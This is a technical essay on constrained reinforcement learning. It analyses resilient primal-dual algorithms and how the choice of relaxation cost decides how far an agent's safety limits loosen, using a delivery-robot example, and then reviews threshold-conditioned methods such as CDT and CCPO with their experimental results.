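The robot alternates between routes B and C. The best attainable value of reward minus relaxation cost is 2.75. On a step with route B, the robot scores about 8 − 2.25 = 5.75, which is 3 above the best value, but it exceeds the relaxed limit by 1. On a step with route C, it scores about −0.25, which is 3 below the best value, and is 1 below the limit. The average deviations from the best value and the limit both approach zero, although every policy is off by 3 units of reward and 1 unit of cost.

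The theorem for ResPG-PD bounds both of these averages. It assumes that some policy stays strictly within some relaxation of the limits, that the slope of h doesn't change too abruptly, and that the cap on λ is twice the bound derived from such a policy. With a step size of 1/√T, both averages are at most a constant divided by √T, so halving this bound on the averages takes four times as many steps. Ding and colleagues note that non-resilient algorithms have the same rate and that the bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

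The constants are large, however. With settings from the first experiment below (γ = 0.9, one limit and h(s) = 0.2s²), the proof bounds the average shortfall by roughly 800/√T. After that experiment's 2,000 steps, the bound is about 18, although no policy can earn more than 10. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take about 650,000 steps. The theorem establishes that the averages converge, but its bound is too loose to predict how good they will be after a run of practical length.

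Ding and colleagues add that the best policy from the T steps will be nearly optimal. Good averages don't imply this. In the alternating robot example, neither B nor C is close to the solution. Their proof constructs a policy whose occupation measure is the average over all steps. For the robot, that is the half-and-half mixture. In a small problem with known transition probabilities, a designer can compute this policy. With a neural network, she would have to draw from saved policies at random, as with fixed limits.

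In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem differently, by training a policy that observes the multipliers as part of its state and continuing to update the multipliers after deployment. A delivery robot using this method would keep switching between B and C, and its average cost would meet the constraint. The method provably samples actions from the optimal policy, but the agent has to keep measuring its costs after training.

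### Optimistic updates

For safety-critical systems, Ding and colleagues want every policy late in training to be good, not just the average. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) had already given two methods for fixed limits whose last iterate, the last policy the algorithm produces, converges. One adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier. The other uses optimistic updates, and ResOPG-PD extends it with a relaxation.

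An ordinary update moves the policy in the direction that was best for the old λ, and λ in the direction that was best for the old policy. Near the solution both directions are soon out of date, so both overshoot. ResOPG-PD keeps two copies of the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier. Each step has two parts:

1. Starting from the main copy, the algorithm takes a trial step in the directions it computed at the previous trial point.
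2. It computes new directions at the trial point, returns to the main copy, and moves the main copy in those new directions.

The main copy's update therefore uses a prediction of the next policy and multiplier. The trial step reuses stored directions, so each step still evaluates only one policy.

The delivery robot illustrates the difference, this time with the full, gradual policy update. The solution is a half-and-half mixture of B and C, with a relaxation of 1.5 and a multiplier of 3. Near it, only the shares of B and C matter, and the updates are linear in the deviations from these values. With a step size of 0.2, the deviations grow by about 1.3 per cent per step under ResPG-PD, so the policy and the multiplier circle around the solution without reaching it. Under ResOPG-PD, they shrink by about 9 per cent per step. ResPG-PD also settles if the step size is below about 0.14. The simplified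 version in the table therefore exaggerates the problem, but a designer with a new task doesn't know in advance which step sizes are small enough.

The theorem for ResOPG-PD shows that the squared distance between the last iterate and the set of solutions shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps t. This distance combines the errors in the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier. ResOPG-PD needs on the order of 1/ε² steps for its last policy to be within ε of the best value of reward minus relaxation cost, about as many as ResPG-PD needs for its averages.

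This stronger guarantee needs more assumptions. In addition to those for ResPG-PD:

- Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state.
- The relaxation cost must be strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises at no less than some fixed rate. A quadratic cost qualifies, but a linear one doesn't.
- All optimal policies must visit the states in the same proportions.
- The step size must be below a cap that depends on the problem.

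*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves a linear rate for the optimistic method with fixed limits, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The proof for the resilient method does not establish this rate because the relaxation adds a quadratic term. This may be a weakness of the proof, since the error does shrink by a constant factor near the robot's solution. Ding and colleagues list a tighter convergence analysis as future work.

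### Which limit the guarantee covers

Both theorems measure violations against the relaxed limit d + s. For the robot, a policy with an average cost of 2 counts as having no violation, although it exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5 by 1.5. ResPG-PD guarantees that the average excess over the nominal limit is at most the average relaxation plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T, which is a weak guarantee if the relaxation is large.

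The relaxed limit also changes during training. At step 2 in the table the algorithm compares the cost with 0.8, and at step 7 with 1.87. A falling violation can therefore mean that the agent has become safer, or only that the limit has loosened. Between steps 1 and 4 the delivery robot's measured violation falls from 2.5 to 1.66, although the robot takes route B throughout and its cost stays the same. Anyone monitoring training should plot the cost and the relaxation separately.

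A corollary for ResOPG-PD states that the final utility is close to the relaxed requirement, either above or below it. This can hold only if the requirement binds. At a nominal limit of 10, the robot's best policy has a cost of 8, so there is no reason to relax the limit and the cost should stay 2 below it.

### Three simulated problems

Ding and colleagues tested the algorithms on three small problems, each with γ = 0.9 and a uniformly random starting state. They ran the experiments in Google Colab notebooks. The requirements are lower bounds on utility.

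| | Random problem | Three locations | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 20 | 3 | 100 |
| Actions per state | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Nominal requirement | at least 8 | at least 7 and 9 | at least 7 and 9 |
| Main relaxation costs | 0.03s², 0.2s², s² | 0.1(s₁² + s₂²) | 0.08(s₁² + s₂²) |
| Step size, ResPG-PD | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Step size, ResOPG-PD | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Steps, ResPG-PD | 2,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
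| Steps, ResOPG-PD | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

The first problem has random transition probabilities, rewards and utilities. Ding and colleagues used a linear program to find the highest utility any policy could reach, which was 5.56. The requirement of 8 is therefore infeasible, and the algorithms have to relax it by at least 2.44. They then computed the exact equilibrium with a quadratic program for comparison.

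ResOPG-PD converged to the equilibrium reward, utility and relaxation at all three prices. ResPG-PD did about as well at prices of 0.2 and 1, but kept oscillating at 0.03. Ding and colleagues attribute ResPG-PD's good behaviour at high prices mainly to the strong convexity of h, and the relaxation update suggests how convexity helps. For a given multiplier λ, the relaxation moves towards λ/(2α), where α is the price. With a step size of 0.2, each update closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance when α is 1, but only 1.2 per cent when α is 0.03. At the low price, the relaxation responds too slowly to damp the swings in λ. Higher prices also led to smaller relaxations, as the theory predicts.

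These results go beyond what the theorems cover, because Ding and colleagues used a step size of 0.2 for both algorithms. For ResPG-PD, it should have been 1/√2000, or about 0.02. For ResOPG-PD, one term in the cap on the step size is about 0.11 with five actions, and another is roughly 0.0001 with these settings. ResOPG-PD still converged, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

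### The monitoring problems

In the second problem, which Ding and colleagues took from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent moves between locations S₀, S₁ and S₂. From S₀ it must go to S₁ or S₂, where it can stay or return to S₀. For each step, it earns a reward of 1 in S₀, 1 unit of the first utility in S₁ or 1.2 units of the second utility in S₂.

The discounted time adds up to 10, so a first utility of 7 requires 70 per cent of the time in S₁, and a second utility of 9 requires 75 per cent in S₂, and the agent can't do both. Both algorithms relaxed the two requirements by different amounts, and neither produced an agent that returned to S₀ at every opportunity or one that never chose to go there. ResPG-PD often oscillated, while the last policy from ResOPG-PD was nearly optimal.

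We can solve this problem by hand for a relaxation penalty coefficient of 0.1. Lowering the first requirement by one unit frees one unit of time for S₀, so its multiplier is 1. Lowering the second by one unit frees 1/1.2 units of time, so its multiplier is 0.83. Dividing each multiplier by twice the penalty coefficient gives the corresponding relaxation.

| | S₀ | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal requirement | – | 7 | 9 |
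| Multiplier | – | 1 | 0.83 |
| Relaxation | – | 5 | 4.17 |
| Final requirement | – | 2 | 4.83 |
| Share of time | 40% | 20% | 40% |

At these multipliers, a step in any of the three locations has a penalised value of 1. Every policy is optimal for the penalised reward, including one that stays in S₁ forever, so the multipliers alone don't determine what the agent should do, and it's not surprising that ResPG-PD oscillates here. The shares of time are unique, as the theorem for ResOPG-PD requires, although many combinations of staying and moving produce them.

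The third problem has three circular areas on a 10 × 10 grid. A robot moves one square at a time in any of four directions, and stays where it is if a move would take it off the grid. The rewards and requirements are the same as before. Ding and colleagues compared ResOPG-PD with a version that lacks the relaxation update and so keeps the infeasible requirements. Without relaxation, the robot didn't monitor S₀, the area that earns the reward, whereas with relaxation it divided its time among all three areas and earned more.

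The comparison shows the effect of enforcing infeasible limits, but that baseline is easy to beat. No policy can meet both requirements, so at least one multiplier keeps rising and the reward for S₀ counts for less and less. The higher reward under relaxation also comes from spending less time in the two required areas, and whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty of 0.08 for relaxing the limits. A harder test would include other ways of handling infeasible limits, such as Calian and colleagues' MetaL method or a fixed limit just inside the feasible range.

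### From exact values to samples

In all three problems, the equations use exact values of Q and of each policy's expected cost. Ding and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so an algorithm can store a separate set of probabilities for every state. They leave sample-based algorithms and function approximation, such as neural networks, to future work. When a problem is this small and its transition probabilities are known, a quadratic program finds the equilibrium directly, so the designer doesn't need either algorithm. The experiments are best seen as a check that the algorithms reach a known answer. Because Ding and colleagues fixed the random seed, the first experiment also doesn't show how results vary across random problems.

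Sampling would affect the relaxation as well as the policy. An agent that estimates its cost from a limited number of runs will sometimes overestimate it, which raises λ and then s. A later underestimate lowers them again, but until then the agent trains against a limit that is too loose. Neither theorem covers these estimation errors, and the experiments don't include them.

No larger test of ResPG-PD or ResOPG-PD seems to have been published by October 2026, though one may exist. Related work has addressed other questions. Andrews and colleagues, who look for the closest feasible problem, illustrate their method on a toy driving task with limits on total acceleration and on danger to pedestrians. These limits can conflict even when a safe policy exists. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) continues work on algorithms whose final policy is reliable.

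Experiments on larger tasks usually still fix the limit for each run. *CSPO* (2026), for example, tests its algorithm under increasingly strict cost limits on PointGoal, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal. It reports that reward grows steadily and that the agent quickly returns to within the limit. The Push and Button tasks would suit a test of the resilient algorithms, because Li and colleagues found that a limit of 20 removed most of the return there. The test could start from a nominal limit of 20 and measure whether the relaxation settles at a similar value across repeated runs when the agent has to estimate every cost from samples.

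## How the choice of relaxation cost decides the outcome

In the resilient formulation, the designer no longer has to guess the limit correctly, but she has to choose the relaxation cost h. The limit loosens until loosening it by one more unit would gain exactly as much reward as it adds to h, so a steep h keeps the limit near her first guess and a shallow one lets it move far away. The main objection is that she couldn't choose a limit well because she didn't know how much reward a unit of cost was worth, and choosing h requires the same knowledge.

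The objection confuses two rates. The slope of the frontier is the rate at which the robot can gain reward by incurring more cost, which nobody knows before training. The slope of h is the rate at which the designer is willing to make that exchange, which she can in principle state without training anything. She needs both rates to pick a good fixed limit, because the best limit is the one where they match, but she needs only her own to pick h. The objection still applies if she doesn't know her own rate, or if small errors in stating it change the result a lot.

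### The delivery robot at different prices

No policy can meet the robot's nominal limit of 0.5. If the relaxation cost is h(s) = αs², a larger α increases the cost of relaxing that limit.

| α | Relaxation | Final limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.08 to 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.02 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 |

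Every α from 0.08 to 0.6 leads to the corner of the frontier, where the robot always takes route B. The relaxation there is 2.5, so the marginal relaxation cost is 5α, and the corner is the solution whenever that cost is between 0.4 and 3. The highest α that leads to the corner is 7.5 times the lowest, which is also the ratio between the frontier's slopes on the two sides, so a sharper corner would make the outcome depend less on the designer's choice of α.

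Away from the corner, the relaxation depends strongly on the relaxation cost α. For α between 0.6 and 3, the relaxation is 1.5/α, so halving α doubles it. A frontier that bends gradually has no corner to keep the limit in place, so the limit shifts with every change in α. The designer can't tell in advance whether the frontier has a corner.

The nominal limit also affects which values of α work. The robot reaches the corner with α between 0.08 and 0.6 if the nominal limit is 0.5, but needs α between 1 and 7.5 if it is 2.8. No single α leads to a final limit of 3 from both guesses, even though the robot, the routes and the harm are the same, because αs² depends on the distance from the guess and not on the amount of harm. A final limit of 3 adds 6.25α to h if the designer guessed 0.5, but only 0.04α if she guessed 2.8. A quadratic h therefore reflects how much she trusts her guess more than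 what a unit of cost is worth to her, which weakens the claim that she needs only her own rate of exchange.

### Units

The number α also has units, reward per squared unit of cost, so multiplying the robot's rewards by some factor has the same effect as dividing α by that factor. This is why doubling the rewards moved the robot's limit from 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 10 also gives a limit of 3, while multiplying them by 100 gives a limit of 8, and the robot then always takes route A.

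Changing the units of cost has an even larger effect, because h squares the relaxation. If an engineer starts recording cost in units one-tenth the size, every cost and the nominal limit become ten times larger. The relaxation of 1.5 becomes 15, and its square grows from 2.25 to 225. If α stays at 1, the final limit falls to the lowest feasible value, 10 in the new units, and the reward falls from 5 to 2. Dividing α by 100 would undo the change.

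The discount factor causes a similar problem. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total of a constant per-step reward or cost by ten. Both totals grow by the same factor, so the slope of the frontier doesn't change. Where the frontier is straight, the same α therefore gives the same absolute relaxation, but that relaxation is a tenth as large relative to the total cost.

A fixed limit depends on the units of cost and on the discount factor too, but not on the units of reward.

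### Limits that were already feasible

A quadratic relaxation cost h loosens every limit that has a positive multiplier, even a feasible one, because its slope is zero at zero relaxation. At α = 1, a nominal limit of 2 becomes 3. Raising α shrinks this effect but never removes it. At α = 15, the limit still becomes 2.1.

A linear relaxation cost behaves differently because it rises at its full rate from the first unit of loosening. Let h(s) = ps, where p is the cost per unit of relaxation, and suppose first that loosening a limit increases h but tightening it doesn't reduce h. With p = 3.5, each unit of loosening from a limit of 2 would gain 3 units of reward but add 3.5 to h, so the limit stays at 2. A nominal limit of 0.5 rises only to 1, the lowest limit that any policy can meet. If tightening reduced h at the same rate, the robot would lose 3 units of reward for each unit of tightening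 but h would fall by 3.5, so the limit of 2 would fall to 1.

| Nominal limit | Final limit, s² | Final limit, p = 3.5 | Final limit, p = 1 | Final limit, p = 3.5 with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

In the last column, the nominal limit has no effect because a linear relaxation cost with credit for tightening is equivalent to a fixed penalty weight on the constraint cost. Without the credit, the final limit is the looser of the nominal limit and the limit at which the frontier's slope drops below p. This seems closer to what a designer means by a limit she would give up only for a good enough reason. It also avoids the problem with the two guesses, since any p between 0.4 and 3 gives a final limit of 3 whether the nominal limit is 0.5 or 2.8.

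Linear relaxation costs share a weakness with fixed penalty weights, because both make the result jump between corners of the frontier. With a nominal limit of 0.5, lowering p from 3.1 to 2.9 moves the final limit from 1 to 3, skipping the limit of 2 that a quadratic cost can give. The convergence theorem for ResOPG-PD also excludes linear costs.

With several limits, a linear relaxation cost can also concentrate all the relaxation on one limit, because one large violation adds as much to h as many small ones with the same total. The monitoring robot in the earlier example had to watch a near room and a far room, and under the quadratic cost it watched them for 40 and 20 per cent of its time. With a linear cost of 1.5 per unit on each limit, it would watch the near room for the full 60 per cent and never visit the far room. Each unit of loosening on the far room's limit gains 2 and adds only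 1.5 to h, however far the limit has already been loosened.

A designer can combine the linear and quadratic costs by setting the cost of loosening a limit by s to ps + αs² and the cost of tightening it to zero. Limits with a multiplier below p then stay at their nominal values, and the rising marginal cost discourages large relaxations of the others. The designer has to choose p and α for each limit, as well as its nominal value.

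### The same choice seen from the multiplier

Each relaxation cost corresponds to a rule about the multiplier λ. The relaxation s and its cost h(s) affect the dual problem only through the largest value of λs − h(s) over all s, called the convex conjugate of h. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* interprets this value as a penalty on the multiplier, added to the dual function for the fixed limit.

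A quadratic relaxation cost h(s) = αs² gives a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, λ²/(4α), so a low α penalises large multipliers heavily.

With a linear relaxation cost ps and no credit for tightening, s is at least zero and λs − h(s) equals (λ − p)s. If λ is at most p, the maximum over s is zero, reached at s = 0. If λ is above p, the expression grows without bound as s grows, so minimizing over λ rules out these values, and p becomes a cap on the multiplier. If tightening earns credit, s can also be negative, and the expression stays bounded only when λ equals p.

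| Relaxation cost | Effect on the multiplier |
|---|---|
| No relaxation allowed | None |
| αs² | Adds a penalty of λ²/(4α) |
| ps for loosening only | Caps λ at p |
| ps with credit for tightening | Fixes λ at p |
| ps + αs² for loosening only | Adds a penalty of (λ − p)²/(4α) once λ exceeds p |

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves the result about the cap for supervised models with a separate limit on every data point. The result is useful in practice because a programmer can clip each multiplier at p after every update instead of storing relaxations.

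The quadratic case has an equally short implementation. Substituting s = λ/(2α) into the usual multiplier update gives

λ ← max(0, (1 − η/(2α))λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. Each update shrinks the multiplier by a fixed percentage before adding the current violation, a technique that machine learning engineers know as weight decay. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.2, the robot's multiplier shrinks by 10 per cent per update. At λ = 3 that is a loss of 0.3, which exactly offsets an average cost 1.5 above the nominal limit of 0.5. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* states the same equivalence for a cost of (β/2)s², with a decay factor of 1 − 1/β. That agrees with the formula here when the step size is 1.

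Because of these equivalences, restricting the multiplier also sets a relaxation cost. The cap that Tessler and colleagues put on the multiplier amounts to a linear relaxation cost. An engineer who adds a little weight decay to stop a multiplier from growing has adopted a quadratic one, and the agent will exceed any limit that reduces its reward. Both settings affect how much harm the system accepts, though this isn't obvious from the code, so reviewers should check them as closely as the limit itself.

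### How three applications set the price

Boero and colleagues had a statistical reason to cap the multipliers. They wanted a model to meet its requirement on every input, but it could train only on a sample. In their formulation, a data point's multiplier measures how much that point's requirement affects the best result, relative to how likely the point is to appear in the sample. A very large multiplier therefore signals that the best result depends on cases the model will rarely see.

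They illustrate this with a problem that can be solved by hand. The goal is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any x that can occur between 0 and 1. The right answer is θ = 0, but a learner with only a sample will choose the smallest x in it. If all values of x are equally likely, the error shrinks as one over the number of examples. If values near 0 are extremely rare, the error can shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand examples to a million only about halves it.

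Boero and colleagues prove an error bound for multipliers capped at p. The bound depends on ordinary sampling error, part of which is multiplied by p. As they point out, a lower cap gives a better bound but permits larger relaxations. The cap therefore makes learning easier partly by changing the problem being solved. In the toy problem, if all values of x are equally likely and the designer sets a penalty of p per unit of average violation, the best θ is 2/(2 + p). At p = 1, θ is two-thirds, and the requirement fails in two-thirds of all cases. Even at p = 98, it fails in 2 per cent of cases.

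In their main experiment, Boero and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a team of AI agents, linked in a given workflow, would solve a given programming task. The tasks came from MBPP and, much less often, HumanEval. The constraint set a maximum prediction loss for every example. They compared ordinary training with an uncapped version and a version capped at p = 1, using ten random seeds. On HumanEval tasks, the capped version had 11.2 per cent lower loss and 10.0 per cent higher accuracy than ordinary training. On MBPP tasks, its loss was 41.1 per cent higher, but its accuracy was only 0.7 per cent lower. The uncapped version reduced the largest losses the most, with nearly all test examples below 1.5.

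Boero and colleagues conclude that lowering the loss on examples the model already classifies correctly has little practical benefit. That holds if users need only a yes or no, but someone who relied on the predicted probabilities would notice a 41 per cent rise in loss. The experiment supports limits on individual examples but is little help in setting the relaxation cost. Boero and colleagues don't explain why they chose a cap of 1, or a cap of 1.3 in a smaller demonstration, where they fitted a smooth curve to noisy points and the cap let the curve miss a few.

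The forecasting study limited the average error at each future time step, so that good predictions at some steps couldn't offset bad ones at others. It covered 288 combinations of eight model designs, nine datasets and four forecast lengths. Fixed limits reduced the spread of errors across time steps by 3.47 per cent on average, and the mean squared error by 4.47 per cent.

Relaxing those limits had mixed results. When the model Autoformer forecast exchange rates 720 steps ahead with fixed limits, it broke them from step 341 onwards, and the multipliers for those steps grew. With relaxed limits, the multipliers were smaller and the model came closer to meeting its requirements overall. On another dataset, relaxation lowered Autoformer's test error from 0.896 to 0.653 for 336-step forecasts but raised it from 0.838 to 1.085 for 192-step forecasts. Another model, FiLM, had a higher test error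 with relaxed limits than with fixed ones at all four forecast lengths on two datasets. Test error can rise even if the theory is right, because its guarantee of a better balance applies to the training objective and not to new data.

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* presents relaxation as a remedy for badly specified limits and gives a squared cost as an example of the relaxation cost h. However, its experiments still included a search over limits. For each combination, it trained at six nominal limits, taken from the errors of an unconstrained model, and kept the limit with the lowest validation error.

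*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* trains transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers, with the requirement that every layer reduce the loss by a set fraction. It adds a quadratic relaxation because no one can guarantee that a network meets all these requirements. In experiments on removing noise from video, a grid search set the relaxation cost, the learning rates and several other settings. At noise levels above those in training, the layer requirements lowered the error in five of nine combinations of network and dataset, made little difference in three and slightly raised it in one. The paper compares networks trained with and without the requirements, so these results are evidence for using them but not for any particular relaxation cost.

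None of the three studies set the relaxation cost by judging how much a unit of relaxation matters. This may be only weak evidence against the idea that such costs are easy to state, because few people have an opinion about the value of one unit of prediction loss, while a delivery company knows what it pays to repair a damaged robot.

### When a price is easier to state, and when no price will do

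A designer often knows a price before she knows a limit, which answers the objection. She can take the price of energy from the electricity tariff, or the price of minor damage from repair bills, without knowing the frontier. A linear h built from that price will find the limit she would have chosen had she known the frontier, as long as her nominal limit is strict enough. Paternain and colleagues took the opposite view, finding penalty weights harder to specify than limits. Both views can be right, because some designers know what a unit of cost is worth and others know how much they can use. If a battery holds 5 units of energy, for example, its owner already has a limit and gains nothing by working out what a unit is worth.

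A method that can relax its limit at a cost also always returns a solution. At a nominal limit of 0.5, the ordinary primal-dual method's multiplier grows without bound, while the resilient version returns a working policy. This is useful if the limit was only a guess but dangerous if it was a real requirement, because the right response to an impossible requirement may be not to deploy the robot. With the ordinary method, the growing multiplier at least lets the designer see that something is wrong. The resilient method settles smoothly at a constraint cost of 2, and she will learn that this is four times her limit only if she checks the relaxation.

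For some requirements, no finite relaxation cost is acceptable. Hardware limits are the simplest case, since no amount of reward lets a motor deliver more thrust than it has. Legal limits are another, because the designer has no authority to trade them for reward. The most serious case is grave and irreversible harm to people, for which Wagner and colleagues argue for a threshold of zero. With any finite relaxation cost, enough reward would justify more harm, and simply rescaling the reward could make it large enough. The people at risk are also often not the ones who receive the reward. Boero and colleagues recommend limits on every data point for settings where violations are unacceptable. Their capped version doesn't suit those settings because it assigns violations a finite cost.

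If the designer still wants to use a penalty for a firm but feasible limit, it should be linear, with a coefficient above the limit's multiplier. Such a penalty prevents any violation, whereas a quadratic one always allows a small violation. She can find a high enough coefficient without knowing the frontier by using one safe policy to bound the multiplier. If she knows only route C and that no route earns more than 10, the bound for a limit of 2 is (10 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 8, so any coefficient above 8 is enough.

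An infeasible limit still goes unnoticed with such a relaxation cost, so it is safer to allow no relaxation of firm requirements and assign relaxation costs only to the others. The firm requirements must then be feasible together. She can test this before training for reward by training the agent only to minimise the largest violation among them. For the delivery robot with a firm limit of 0.5, that run would end on route C with a violation of 0.5, and she would know that she needs a safer route or a different robot.

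## Policies that take the threshold as an input, 2023 to the present

A designer who can specify neither a limit nor a penalty weight can train one policy that takes the limit as an input alongside the state. The operator then sets the limit at deployment. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. Bohez and colleagues had already trained a policy of this kind in 2019, but since 2023 such threshold-conditioned policies have become a separate line of research.

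The policy has to behave well at thresholds it wasn't trained on. If it needed a training run for every threshold, the designer could just as well train a separate policy for each.

### Prompting an agent with a target cost

In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy that takes the threshold as an input. They used only recorded runs and did not let the agent act in its environment during training. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous, but it makes multipliers unreliable. A new policy's cost has to be estimated from runs of other policies, so the estimate may be biased. The multiplier update compares that estimate with a fixed limit, so a small underestimate can make the agent unsafe, and a small overestimate can make it overcautious.

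The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trains a transformer to imitate recorded actions and has no multiplier. Before training, the algorithm labels each step of each recorded run with the total reward and total cost collected from that step to the end of the run. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these two totals and the recent states and actions. At deployment, the user enters a target reward and a target cost for the whole run, such as 80 and 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost the agent just collected from these targets.

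A user can easily enter an impossible pair of reward and cost targets. Suppose the delivery robot's records contain trips on all three routes, and the user enters a reward of 10 and a cost of 3. Only route A earns that much, and its cost is 8. Liu and colleagues prepare the network for such conflicts by adding relabelled runs to the data. For an impossible pair, the algorithm finds the recorded run with the highest reward among those within the target cost, here a trip on route B, and adds a copy labelled with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3. The network then learns to stay within the target cost even if it misses the target reward.

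This procedure applies the limit to single runs, so for a target cost of 2 it would pick route C instead of the better mixture of B and C.

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table scales the results so that a reward of 100 matches the best recorded run and a cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
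| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelled runs | 84.97 | 1.54 |
| CDT without random actions | 86.02 | 4.55 |
| Earlier Decision Transformer plus a cost target | 86.37 | 4.42 |
| Imitating only the safe runs | 71.04 | 0.39 |

The fourth row shows that adding the limit as an input isn't enough to make a policy obey it. CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks and earned more reward than an agent that imitated only safe runs.

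They then held the target reward fixed and varied the target cost. Within the range of the data, the actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it. Beyond the highest recorded cost, it levelled off, so a very high target produced only the highest-cost behaviour the agent had learned. A simpler imitation method that also took the target cost as an input did worse beyond the data, with its cost rising sharply on one task and its reward falling on the others.

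These data were unusually suitable, though. Liu and colleagues recorded them while training another agent whose limit they gradually raised from 5 or 10 to 80, then thinned out the runs to cover the combinations of cost and reward more evenly. A company whose records all come from one way of operating would have far fewer examples of what to do at other limits. CDT also needs reward and cost to be measured after every step when it is in use, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no rigorous safety guarantee.

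### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

Yao and colleagues' method, CCPO, learns from data that a few agents collect by interacting with the environment, each with its own fixed limit.

The first estimates how much reward and cost will follow each action. These values depend on the limit, because the limit affects what the agent will do afterwards. CCPO splits each estimate into two lists of M numbers,

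Q(s, a, d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d),

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The list ψ depends only on the state and action, and z only on the limit. Once a network has learned both, it can estimate values at a new limit by computing a new z, without any data from that limit.

In the second part, the algorithm takes many limits, including ones at which no agent collected data, and solves a small problem for each. It looks for the action probabilities that give the most estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within d and staying close to the current policy π. The solution has the form

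new probability of a ∝ π(a) · exp((Q_reward − λQ_cost)/η),

where λ is the multiplier and η controls how sharply the policy favours better actions. Finding λ and η is a convex problem with only two unknowns, so the algorithm can solve it for every limit without another training run.

For the delivery robot, suppose the current policy takes each route a third of the time and η is 1 (in CCPO, the convex problem would set it). The solutions are then:

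| Limit | λ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.55 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 2.5 | 2.45 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1% | 96% | 3% | 7.84 |

This form avoids the scalarization fallacy, since routes B and C tie at λ = 3 and get equal shares. The cost also changes gradually with λ instead of jumping from one route's cost to another's. The robot loses a little reward at a limit of 3 because the formula gives every route a nonzero share.

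The third part trains a single neural network on all these solutions by supervised learning. The network takes the state and the limit as inputs and learns to reproduce the action probabilities the second part found for that limit. The algorithm repeats the second and third parts as the policy improves. Yao and colleagues note that CCPO requires more computation than primal-dual methods because it solves these convex problems.

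### The test at unseen limits

Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, and evaluated the resulting policy at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. They ran 50 episodes at each limit for each of five random seeds. The violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

They compared CCPO with two simpler approaches. One gives the limit to an ordinary algorithm (SAC with a multiplier) as part of the state. The other uses TRPO to train a separate policy at each of the three limits and blends the two nearest policies for any limit in between. Each cell gives the average reward and the average violation.

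| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the state | Blended TRPO policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711, 0.59 | 774, 5.32 | 699, 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 406, 1.60 | 332, 12.18 | 461, 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631, 0.32 | 694, 13.24 | 381, 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 459, 0.23 | 356, 8.66 | 462, 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 661, 3.13 | 616, 8.47 | 630, 0.22 |

Over the first four tasks, the average violation was 0.69 for CCPO and 16.72 for the blended policies. Doubling the number of TRPO policies to six lowered the blended policies' average only to 12.49. Most of the difference comes from Drone-Run, but CCPO's average is still clearly lower without that task, at 0.84 compared with 6.30.

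The four-task average leaves out Ant-Run, where the blended policies violated the limits less than CCPO and earned about 5 per cent less reward. Blending therefore did better on this task under Yao and colleagues' rule that the safer method is the better one, which contradicts their claim that blending can hardly handle it.

Both added parts seem to matter. On Drone-Circle, removing the split value estimates raised the violation from 0.32 to 8.67, and removing the step that solves for each limit raised it to 2.36. Reward fell in both cases.

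The blended policies are a weaker baseline than they could have been. For limits outside the trained range, one of the blending weights is negative, so the weights can't be probabilities of choosing a policy, and the method must blend actions instead. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a blend may drive straight into it. The main comparison doesn't include the option of tossing a coin before each run and following one policy throughout. If the policies trained at 20 and 40 both meet their limits, a fair coin gives an average cost of at most 30 with no further training. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, CAPS, which switches between pre-trained policies with different trade-offs.

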